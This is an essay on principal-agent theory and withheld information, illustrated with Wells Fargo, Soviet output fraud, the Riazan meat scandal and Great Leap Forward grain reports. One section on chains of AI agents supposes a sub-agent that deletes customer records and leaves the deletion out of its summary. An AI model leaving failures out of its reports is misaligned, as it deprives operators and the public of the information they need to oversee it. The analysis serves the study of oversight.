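# How Principals Monitor Agents Who May Withhold Information

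## Principals, subordinates and supervisors

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about how the work is going and may have reasons to withhold some of that information. Economists developed the theory from about 1970 onwards, but rulers with distant governors had the problem long before, and shareholders, patients and regulators have it now. "Agent" now also means an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps and with little human direction, so "subordinate" is the clearer word for whoever does the delegated work, and "AI agent" for the software.

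On 8 September 2016 the board of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees in a little over five years for improper sales practices, including opening accounts without customers' authorization. The independent directors concluded in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that the head of the bank's retail division (the Community Bank) and the division's risk officer had kept this number from the board.

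The board was the principal here and the Community Bank was the subordinate. A principal relies on supervisors to watch a subordinate, and in this case they were a corporate risk department, an audit department, and the risk officer inside the division. To understand the Community Bank, the chief risk officer at head office depended on the divisional risk officer, who answered mainly to the division's head. (Economists call it capture when a supervisor comes to serve the people it supervises.) The auditors reviewed the division's controls, found them largely effective, and did not think it their job to ask why so many people were breaking the rules.

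This account comes from the board itself, which was under criticism and had an interest in appearing uninformed. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the investigation had failed at everything it set out to do. Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services wrote of "red flags everywhere", starting with an internal investigation in 2004 that found a rise in sales misrepresentation. The directors also had part of the dismissal total before September 2016. In May 2016 their audit committee received figures of 1,327 dismissals for 2014 and 960 for 2015, and in July it received a figure of 483 for the first five months of 2016. The directors conceded that they should have insisted on more detail from 2014 on.

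### What delegation costs

The standard accounting for all this comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves some delegated decision-making, and they defined agency costs as the sum of three items:

- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to watch and restrain the subordinate;
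- bonding costs, which the subordinate pays to guarantee good conduct;
- the residual loss, which is the money value of whatever divergence remains after both have done what is worth doing.

Monitoring, as they use the term, includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is a less familiar term. A management bonds itself when, for example, it pays an outside auditor to vouch for its accounts so that shareholders will trust it with their money.

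The residual loss rarely falls to zero, because extra monitoring can cost more than it saves. Suppose a head office loses 100 a year through bad decisions at a branch that it never inspects. One inspector costs 20 and cuts the loss to 50. A second costs another 20 and cuts it to 40. Agency costs are 100 with no inspector, 70 with one and 80 with two, so the head office should hire one and accept the remaining loss of 50. The best available arrangement therefore leaves some trouble undetected, and a principal who later discovers some has not necessarily monitored too little.

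Spending on monitoring also does not guarantee information. The Wells Fargo board backed large budget increases for the corporate risk department for 2014 to 2016, but it failed to get the total in those years.

### Hidden action, hidden information and withholding

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides principal-agent problems into two types. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the subordinate does. For instance, a patient cannot check whether a physician is being as diligent as possible. The patient also cannot reliably judge the physician's diligence by whether the treatment worked, because recovery depends partly on luck.

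In a hidden-information problem, the subordinate has observed something that the principal has not. The principal may see the subordinate's action but be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is the planned economy, in which each factory's managers know its capacity better than the planning office does and may prefer to understate it because a lower target is easier to meet. Many economists call hidden-action problems moral hazard and hidden-information problems adverse selection, insurance terms that Arrow thought fitted only special cases.

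Pay can do much to address hidden action, where a principal can't observe what an agent does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) illustrate this with a toy example of a gold mine in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A miner who works hard makes a find worth $2,000 with probability two thirds and one worth $500 otherwise. For a miner who shirks, these probabilities are reversed. Because the miner has nowhere else to work, the owner sets a fixed wage of zero. The miner then shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a rich find, the miner has a reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit after the bonus rises to about $1,433, even though the owner never observes the miner's effort. However, the bonus gives the miner no reason to tell the owner that the seam is running out.

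Bengt Holmström, later a Nobel laureate for his work on contracts, met that second difficulty in his first job. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) recounts how the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom sent him round its factories at 23 to collect data for a computer model that would advise top management on where to invest. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. The data came "slowly and hesitantly", and after some months he proposed dropping the project. He suspected gaming, but he also thought that good data would have been hard to get even from well-meaning staff.

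Withholding, lying and ignorance are different problems, and the Wells Fargo case has examples of all three. Withholding means knowing something the principal would want to know and not passing it on. In May 2015 the board's risk committee was told that the Community Bank had dismissed 230 employees, but it was not told the division-wide total, which was far higher, even though it had expressly asked for it. Lying means stating a falsehood, as a banker did by recording a sale that the customer had never agreed to. Ignorance means not knowing what the principal would want to know. The human resources department had a great deal of information on sales misconduct in its systems, but nobody there had developed a way to consolidate it.

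Borderline cases are hard to classify. Many directors felt that the division head's presentation to the full board in October 2015 minimized the problem, which can be withholding or lying, depending on the wording. The distinction still matters because it affects what a principal can do. Checking statements against evidence catches lies, but it can miss withholding entirely, because every statement in an incomplete account may be true. Penalties do little about ignorance until somebody starts keeping the right records.

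### Which signals are worth using

A principal who cannot see the work usually has limited evidence about it, such as complaints, sensor readings or the results of a neighbouring branch. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that any signal, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides if it provides information about the subordinate's action beyond what the result of the work already shows. This finding is now known as the informativeness principle.

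The reasoning behind it resembles statistical inference. Write *x* for the result of the work, which depends on effort and luck. The best contract compares how likely *x* is if the subordinate worked hard with how likely it is if the subordinate slacked. It pays a bonus when the evidence favours hard work and imposes a penalty when the evidence favours slacking, and it goes further in either direction the stronger the evidence is. Now add a second signal, *y*. If *y* shifts that comparison, the contract should depend on it. If the distribution of *y* is the same whatever the subordinate did, once one knows *x*, then *y* is useless. In symbols, with *e* for effort, the useless case is

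*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) · *h*(*y* | *x*),

where effort does not appear in the last term. Tying pay to such a signal would only load the subordinate with extra risk.

Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglars take. The size of the loss then adds no evidence about the precautions beyond the break-in itself, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest.

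The number of accounts a Wells Fargo branch opened showed little about whether customers wanted them, but the company's Community Bank also tracked the share of new accounts that ever received more than a token deposit. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the sales goals were getting harder to reach. The figure was noisy, since people leave accounts empty for many reasons, but under Holmström's result noise alone is not a reason to ignore it.

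A signal can also help by carrying information about luck. If every branch in a region has a bad year, one branch's bad year is weaker evidence against its manager.

The theorem has limits. It assumes that the subordinate dislikes risk. A subordinate who did not could pay the principal a fixed sum and keep the rest, like a tenant farmer on a fixed rent, and the principal would have no need to watch. The original proof also relied on a mathematical shortcut that examines only small changes in effort, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a condition that does not require it. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) addresses a more practical limit. The theorem establishes that a better signal has some benefit, but a principal deciding whether to buy one needs to know how large that benefit is compared with the price.

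Employers' practice also differs from the theory. Arrow observed that real contracts are far simpler than the models imply, and that physicians' fees, his best example of hidden action, do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Complicated contracts are costly to write and verify, and superiors judge people on things that nobody could have specified in advance. Holmström came to think that strong financial incentives inside firms can do serious damage, and he cites Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Comparing colleagues can spoil cooperation or lead them to collude. Holmström's 1979 result is therefore more useful for deciding what a principal should look at than for deciding what to pay for.

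### The chain above an AI agent

The cases so far have involved one principal and one subordinate, with supervisors beside them. An AI agent sits near the bottom of a longer chain. The public and the government that acts for it are at the top. Below them is the developer, the company that trains the AI model, followed by the operator, the company or person that runs the AI agent for its own purposes. The agent comes next, and it often has sub-agents below it, which are other AI agents that take on parts of the job. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect AI agents to delegate to one another much more as companies deploy more of them.

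Each party in the middle of the chain is principal to the one below and subordinate to the one above. Jensen and Meckling noticed the same thing about ordinary companies, where agency costs arise "at every level of the organization". At the lowest link the hidden information is quite literal. A language model works from a context window, the limited stretch of text that it can take in at one time. Rauba and colleagues point out that whatever a sub-agent has read there is private to it unless it goes into the output that the sub-agent hands back. (They call the AI agent that hands out the tasks a "supervisor agent"; in the terms used above it is a principal.)

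Two of the links fit the theory loosely. The public has no contract with an AI developer, so Jensen and Meckling's definition does not strictly cover that relationship, but Arrow's does, since he treated society as the principal and a polluter as its agent. Ross, in one of the first formal treatments of the subject, had already counted the state and the governed as an example of agency. The link between developer and operator is odder, because it runs both ways. As the developer's customer, the operator is a principal who wants to know how good the model is. But the operator knows more about what AI agents do once they are at work, and the developer needs to be told. When a developer runs its own AI agents, it is also the operator, so the link disappears.

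In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents, but doubts that the usual remedies will work on systems that operate at such speed and scale. Information can be lost at each stage of reporting, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Suppose a sub-agent deletes some customer records while tidying a database, then restores most of them. Its summary may mention the tidying but not the deletion. If the summary does include the deletion, the AI agent above may drop it from a final report that is meant to be short. The operator may read about the deletion and see no reason to tell the developer. The developer may hear about it and leave it out of what it publishes.

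Modest losses add up quickly along such a chain. Five parties make four links. If each link passes on 80% of the bad news that reaches it, 80% survives the first link, 64% the second, 51% the third and 41% the fourth:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If each of four links in the reporting chain passes on 80% of the failures it hears about, the public and the government hear of about 41 of every 100 failures at the bottom. For 80 to arrive, every link would have to pass on about 95%. Removing one link, as when the developer is also the operator, raises the share from 41% to 51%. Where the links are unequal, the worst one matters most. Three links at 95% and one at 40% deliver only 34%, and raising the weakest link to 80% doubles that.

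The calculation assumes that each link passes on 80% of what it receives, and that what one link drops doesn't depend on what the others would drop. If everyone in the chain is reluctant to pass on the same sort of news, the first link removes it and the later ones pass on nearly all of what remains. About 80% then reaches the top instead of 41%, but the missing fifth is the news that everyone below would have preferred to withhold.

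## When silence reveals bad news and when it hides it

A principal who expects subordinates to hold back bad news can learn something from a missing report. If branches that are doing well always send in their figures, a branch that sends nothing is probably doing badly. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a subordinate cannot gain by withholding information and the principal learns everything. Economists call this result unravelling. Later work found that it breaks down as soon as the principal is unsure whether the subordinate had anything to report.

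### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may put any true label on the box, however vague, or leave it blank. If it is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples, for example, could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller can do no better than give the true number.

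The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose a branch's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The branch manager knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants head office to rate the branch as highly as possible. Head office starts by rating a silent branch at the average, 0.5. Every manager whose branch is above 0.5 then reports, so the silent branches lie between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Once head office lowers its rating to 0.25, the managers of branches between 0.25 and 0.5 report as well. The rating halves with each round, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. A head office that anticipates this rates a silent branch at zero from the start.

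Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Write *v*(*x*) for what the product is worth on average given the salesman's data *x*, and *p*(*x*) for the value that buyers put on it after hearing the report. The salesman could always disclose everything, so a report that he prefers must do at least as well:

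*p*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*x*) for every *x*.

But buyers who understand the salesman's motives get the average right, so the mean of *p* over all products equals the mean of *v*. If no product is rated too low and the average is correct, no product can be rated too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing information.

Neither proof relies on reputation or competition. Grossman chose the case that gives a seller the most reason to mislead, a monopolist who sells to each customer only once. A principal can therefore apply the argument to a new subordinate with no track record.

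### What the argument needs

The argument rests on six premises:

- The principal can check any statement in a report, so the subordinate can leave things out but cannot lie.
- The principal knows that the subordinate has the information.
- Reporting costs the subordinate nothing.
- The principal can take in everything there is to report, and knows what to ask about.
- The subordinate always gains from looking better, and the principal knows this.
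- The principal draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, and the subordinate expects it.

Grossman warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. In the branch example, suppose a report takes time and trouble worth 0.1 to the manager. If everyone below some cut-off *t* stays silent, head office rates silence at *t*/2. A manager at the cut-off gets *t* − 0.1 from reporting and *t*/2 from silence, which are equal when *t* = 0.2, so the worst fifth of branches stay silent. Head office still gets their average right, but it cannot tell a branch at 0.19 from one at 0.01, the one it most wants to find. Punishment for reporting a failure is also a cost of disclosure, and it may be far larger than the paperwork.

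Limited attention can also let silence hide bad news. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a division has twenty performance measures and the board has time for five. The board will see the best five and can infer that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of these, but it cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

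A principal may also not know what to ask. Grossman's example is a house, which has so many possible defects that listing every part that works would be far too expensive. A legal duty to disclose known defects avoids this problem because the seller has to mention only what is wrong. But he thought that broad duties could backfire. A seller who fears being sued over any omission could hand over so much material, some of it irrelevant, that the buyer can no longer pick out what matters. Grossman saw no need for a disclosure law where disclosure is free and the buyer knows what to ask, but he urged "extreme caution" in applying that conclusion where disclosure is costly.

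What silence reveals also depends on whether the subordinate wants to look more or less capable. The factory managers in Arrow's planned economy wanted to look less capable than they were. If the planning office knows this, it should reverse the inference and assume that a silent factory has a lot of spare capacity. But if some managers want an easy target and others want to attract investment, the office doesn't know how to interpret silence, and both kinds of manager can use it to conceal their capacity.

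### When the subordinate may not know

The Wells Fargo risk committee asked for a dismissal total but did not get it. The Community Bank might have had the total and withheld it, or perhaps nobody had added it up.

Unravelling requires the principal to rule out the possibility that a silent agent has nothing to report. Milgrom called this an extreme assumption, because his buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested letting the amount of data vary at random, without buyers being able to verify it, but he did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. If unravelling worked, they would have to publish it. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information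 to release, which allows informed managers to keep bad news to themselves. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

We can put numbers on the branch example by changing one assumption. The manager now knows the branch's quality with probability *q*, and otherwise knows nothing and has to stay silent. A manager who doesn't know cannot prove it, and *q* does not depend on the branch's quality.

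Suppose informed managers stay silent below a cut-off *t*. Head office then receives silence from two groups:

- uninformed managers, who make up a share 1 − *q* of all branches and whose branches have an average quality of 1/2;
- informed managers who are withholding, who make up a share *qt* and whose branches have an average quality of *t*/2.

Head office rates a silent branch at the average over both groups:

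rating of silence = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

A manager at the cut-off must be indifferent between proving a quality of *t* and accepting the rating for silence, so this expression must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

Unravelling still begins, but it soon stops. When *q* = 0.5, head office starts by rating silent branches at 0.5, and informed managers whose branches are better than that report. The rating falls to 0.417, a few more managers report, and it settles at about 0.414. It can't fall further because half of all managers have nothing to report, and their ordinary branches keep up the average among the silent ones.

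| Chance that the manager knows (*q*) | Informed managers stay silent below (*t*) | Silent branches, as a share of all branches | Branches with withheld news, as a share of all branches | Branches with withheld news, as a share of silent branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

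The cut-off falls as *q* rises, so a subordinate who almost certainly knows can hide only the very worst news. But it falls slowly, and even when managers know in 99 cases out of 100, the worst 9% of branches can stay hidden. The share of branches that withhold news first rises, from 21% at *q* = 0.5 to 25% at *q* = 0.75, because more managers know of bad news they could hide. A head office that buys its branches better reporting software may therefore have more bad news concealed from it for a while.

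Head office does better when it can prove that a manager knew the branch's quality. Suppose *q* = 0.9 and that, in nine out of ten cases where a manager knows the quality, a record shows that the manager knew but not what the figure was. The record might be an email receipt, a signature on an inspection sheet or an AI agent's action log. Managers know when such a record exists. Those with a record cannot claim ignorance, so the original unravelling argument applies and they report everything. Informed managers without a record can stay silent below 0.42 instead of 0.24, because a manager without a record now has only a 47% chance of being informed. But there are few such managers, so the share of all branches with withheld news falls from 22% to about 4%.

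Such records also help subordinates who really are ignorant, because they can show what a manager had and had not been told. Without them, head office gives every silent branch the same rating, whatever the reason for the silence. At *q* = 0.99 that rating is 0.09, although branches with uninformed managers average 0.5.

Kwon's article describes another way withholding can be discovered. Investors may learn bad news from another source and fear the worst. Management then releases information showing that things are not quite so bad, which reveals that it had been withholding that information. In the branch example with *q* = 0.5, a manager whose branch is at 0.35 would stay silent. Suppose head office then hears from a customer that the branch cannot be better than 0.5. The rating for silence drops to 0.21, so the manager now does better by proving 0.35. The late report is evidence that the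 manager knew the figure all along, unless they could have obtained it only recently. A principal can therefore learn something about who is withholding from the timing of reports after a scandal, as well as from their content.

### When nobody can check the report

So far subordinates have been able to omit information but not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats that as one extreme of a continuum. The other extreme is cheap talk, where the principal cannot verify anything and lying carries no penalty. In the classic treatment, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) found that a better-informed sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

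In a simple case, head office wants to give each branch a budget equal to its quality, again between 0 and 1, and the manager wants 0.1 more. Both are worse off the further the budget is from what they want, and large misses hurt disproportionately. If head office believed exact reports, a manager at 0.5 would claim 0.6, so head office can't trust exact reports. But a cruder report can be credible. Suppose the manager says only whether quality is below or above 0.3. Head office then sets the budget at the average of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two budgets, so has no preference between them. Managers below 0.3 prefer the smaller budget and those above prefer the larger, so none has a reason to lie.

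With a gap of 0.1 between the two sides' wishes, no finer division than this one is credible. With a gap of 0.02, a manager can credibly distinguish five intervals, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The intervals are narrowest at the bottom because a subordinate who wants to look good has little reason to fake a report of serious trouble. Head office can therefore take such a report fairly literally, whereas "we are doing well" covers more than a third of the scale. Once the gap reaches 0.25, talk conveys nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the two limiting cases. Full revelation is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is no more informative than babbling when one side's gain is the other's loss.

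The effect of a subordinate's ambition therefore depends on whether head office can check reports. The manager in the unravelling argument wants the highest possible rating whatever the truth. With checkable reports, this leads to full disclosure, because any manager who can prove a better figure will do so. If head office cannot check, every manager sends whichever message brings the highest rating, so the messages carry no information.

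A principal that cannot check a statement about quality may still be able to check a result. In Grossman's example, a seller can't easily prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A full warranty pays the buyer the whole difference in value between a working car and a broken one, so the buyer no longer needs to know how likely a breakdown is. If a seller offers a smaller warranty on terms that look attractive only for a reliable car, buyers should suspect that the seller expects breakdowns, because the seller of a reliable car would make more from the full warranty. In Jensen and Meckling's terms this is bonding, and a subordinate can do it by staking pay on an outcome that the principal will eventually see.

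Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, and noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold burglar alarms. His result assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, or at least not in a way that makes the best level of warranty cover depend on the car's quality. Subordinates would also struggle to offer a warranty, because few of them could pay for the damage they might do. A branch manager could forfeit a bonus, but that would not cover the losses from a bank-wide scandal.

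### How people read silence in practice

Whether principals are suspicious enough, as the last premise requires, is an empirical question. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested it in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked senders how they thought receivers would act, and receivers what information they thought lay behind a sender's silence.

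Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely. Both sides' beliefs help to explain why. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average they were right. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, but many believed that silent senders had more favourable information than they actually did, so withholding was a sensible response.

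In the branch example, suppose that every manager is informed. If head office rated silent branches correctly, every manager would report. If it instead rates them halfway between the overall average of 0.5 and the rating that the evidence supports, managers of branches below one third stay silent. Even if head office goes 90% of the way to the correct rating, the worst 9% can still hide, about as many as could hide if it rated silence correctly but managers were informed only 99% of the time. More can hide when both problems are present. If managers are informed 90% of the time, the cut-off is 0.24 when head office rates silence correctly and 0.38 when it goes only halfway.

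Board members and regulators differ from the players in an experimental game. They may be harder to fool because they have spent their careers dealing with subordinates, or easier to fool because a real subordinate can offer excuses for a missing report that the game does not allow. The finding about feedback probably matters more for them than the average level of trust. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to interpret silence if they keep finding out what was behind it. A head office gets that feedback only if someone checks some of the silent branches.

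## Why subordinates stop reporting bad news

The branch managers in the earlier examples kept quiet to protect a rating. Real subordinates often have more at stake, because a principal uses the same report to learn about the work, set the next target and decide whom to punish. A factory director who admits to a bad month helps the ministry plan, but he may lose his bonus or his job for it.

*The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) describes officials at every level of the Soviet economy sending orders down and receiving reports, "some distorted and the rest incomplete". The leaders could not handle the raw detail, so they depended on subordinates to select and summarize it.

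### Targets that only go up

Soviet planners tended to set each target "from the achieved level", by adding to the last result. This causes the ratchet effect, in which a subordinate who does well this year faces a harder target next year and so has a reason to hide what he could do.

Suppose a factory can make 110 units in a good year and 100 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The target is 100. The director earns a bonus of 10 for meeting it and another 2 for beating it by ten units. The ministry raises the target to the best result so far and never lowers it. If the first year is good and the director delivers 110, he collects 12. The target then rises to 110, which he can meet only in good years, so his bonus averages 5 a year from then on. Over five years he can expect 12 + 4 × 5 = 32. If he delivers 100 every year, he gets 50. The ministry loses ten units in every good year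 and never finds out that the factory could have made them.

The ratchet therefore leads directors to hide good news first. But a director who has let his target rise to 110 must also explain missing it in every bad year, which gives him a reason to hide bad news too.

A principal can weaken the ratchet by promising not to use what it learns. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes an attempt in China. From 1955, officials estimated a normal yield for each piece of land and fixed the state's share of that yield for three years, so peasants who grew more did not have to sell more to the state. In 1958 the government dropped this policy and based its share on forecasts of the coming harvest, just as local officials began to exaggerate their harvests enormously.

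### The price of admitting failure

A ruler who hears that an order has failed does not know whether the subordinate shirked or the order was impossible. Markevich, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models this choice. The subordinate knows which it was and the ruler doesn't. If the order is important enough, the ruler's best response to any failure is to punish the subordinate and send extra resources at the same time, because that secures the result in either case. Where the incentives are strong enough to keep people working on feasible orders, only the impossible ones fail, and the ruler punishes the people who received them anyway. (In the model they have stopped trying, since effort cannot help.)

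The subordinate could instead argue to the principal that the plan is wrong. In Harrison's version, this takes time and effort, and the principal compensates the subordinate for it only if persuaded. Suppose a corrected plan is worth 10 more to the subordinate, and the time and effort amount to a loss of 5. Speaking up is then worthwhile if the chance of persuading the principal is above one third. If a subordinate who fails to persuade the principal is also fired, bringing the total loss to 100, the chance has to be above about 91%. A principal who fires a few complainers can therefore silence many people who are probably right.

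Harrison (2010) reports in *Forging Success* that a Soviet manager who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Many managers kept hidden stocks of materials for bad months. When those ran out, some added fictional output to their reports, a practice so common that Russian had a word for the additions, *pripiski*.

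Some of these directors reported output before they had produced it, then caught up later. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan in full. It didn't finish the August tanks until 15 September, and so ended September with 44% of that month's plan undone. The regional party leadership knew, and gave the director until 5 October to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% for September, but it didn't complete the work until 15 October. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew that it hadn't earned the prize complained.

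Other schemes involved goods that never changed hands. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine obtained receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that they promised to store until spring, and the state procurement office paid them 340 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone. The farms then paid the office the retail price of 700 rubles a ton to buy them back. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the office had made its usual sales, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the workers who should have eaten the potatoes went hungry.

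Harrison worked from summaries of 59 trials in 1946 and 1947 and from 88 party investigations covering 1943 to 1962. The average fraud hid a shortfall of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. The files cover only detected frauds, and officials probably selected the more striking ones, so these averages are a poor guide to the typical fraud. Soviet émigrés told interviewers that small falsifications were everywhere and large ones were rare. Harrison agrees about the small ones and argues that the files contain only a tiny fraction of them.

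The trials show that a falling number of cases can mean little. They followed a secret decree of July 1946 against *pripiski*. By June 1947 the Russian republic's justice minister was asking to stop sending monthly reports, because there were hardly any new cases and none concerned offences committed after the decree. Yet the party's files show new peaks in 1952 and 1960.

Those peaks also weaken the economist Alec Nove's 1956 suggestion that managers probably cheated about equally every year, in which case official growth rates could be right even if the reported level of output was too high. If real output stays at 100 while exaggeration rises from 5% to 25%, reported output grows by 19%. Harrison found that the frauds were larger in the years when investigators recorded more of them, which fits an increase in cheating better than an increase in policing. But investigators recorded fewer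 than five cases a year, which is limited evidence for any claim about timing.

### The Riazan meat campaign

The 1960 peak coincided with a national scandal centred on Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs what happened there from the party's transcripts and reports.

The Soviet region of Riazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958. On 30 December the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons for 1959. A few days later an envoy arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to raise the pledge to 150,000. Khrushchev wanted to catch up with the United States in meat production and needed a region to lead the way. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party chief, agreed. The pledge appeared on the front page of *Pravda*, the party newspaper, and in February Khrushchev came to Riazan to praise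 it.

The region did not have enough cattle to meet the plan. In October Larionov called in the district secretaries and asked them one after another, in front of their colleagues, whether they would meet it. They all said yes. One of them recalled that nobody asked any of them how he would do it.

On 16 December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later worked out roughly where the figure came from:

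| What officials counted | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat that the region really produced | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted while still on the farms | 31,200 |
| Meat on false receipts | 16,800 |

These estimates add up to 147,500 tons, and Gorlizki thinks the one for false receipts is too low. Agents spent 237 million rubles on meat from neighbouring regions and even from Moscow shops. These purchases were legal but added nothing to the country's supply. A government resolution also allowed farms to count thin cattle at their current weight and fatten them for the following year, but officials in Riazan counted some of these animals twice and invented others. The false receipts were plain fraud, in which cooperatives sold meat back to the farms and the farms delivered it to the state again as new. Most of the exaggeration rested on practices that the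 rules allowed in some form, so an auditor who checked only whether each type of transaction was permitted would have missed much of it.

People tried to warn Moscow. In the spring of 1959, agriculture ministry inspectors found faked receipts, but Larionov and two colleagues went to the capital and had the inquiry stopped. In April 1960, Aleksei Evtiukhin, a procurement official, wrote to Khrushchev describing how village stores and farms had traded the same paper back and forth, and asked where the meat was. The district secretary, a longtime ally of Larionov's, called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. The secretary also collected more than 60 signatures on a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down.

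By then Khrushchev had publicly vouched for Larionov as a serious man who would never make an unrealistic pledge. Averkii Aristov, who in effect ran the party's bureau for the Russian republic, had also defended him. But by the summer of 1960 the region could no longer suppress all the leaks, and investigations in the autumn established the real figure. Larionov killed himself on 22 September, the day before he was due to lose his post.

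Even after that, party officials across the country were not told the full truth. At a closed meeting in December, a member of the party's top leadership said that Riazan had not fulfilled even two annual plans of 51,000 tons each, let alone three. A week later, Aristov wrote to party secretaries across the country that the region had fulfilled two, to protect Khrushchev's reputation. Aristov lost his own job over the affair, and Khrushchev's colleagues held it against Khrushchev when they removed him in 1964. When a false result is corrected, a principal who publicly endorsed it stands to lose almost as much as the subordinate who reported it.

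### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly, and local officials competed to report enormous harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons a hectare. By late September the record claim for wheat was 64 tons, and the record for rice reached about 450 tons. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that reported their 1958 grain output to the central government, and all of them exaggerated it, by anywhere from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

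The leaders in Beijing knew the figures were too high. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture allowed for exaggeration, estimated the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million. Like the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment, the leaders were sceptical, but not nearly sceptical enough. Believing they had a surplus, they cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959 and exported a record 4.16 million tons, while output fell by 15%. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine killed more than four million people that year and more than ten million in 1960.

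Officials had seen Mao purge his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for a letter that criticized the Great Leap Forward and its false reports. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever would please their local leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case the central government ever asked for them.

Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine from what officials did with the grain, because historians can't observe that knowledge. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain collected by the state to return to hungry villages. For each year from 1954 to 1966, the researchers estimated whether these two flows responded to how badly a province was suffering, measured in four ways, including excess deaths and births. They allowed for population,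 urbanization, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces. Provincial officials were sending more grain back to the worst-hit areas by 1959 at the latest. The central government did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, and on one measure it took more from them in 1959.

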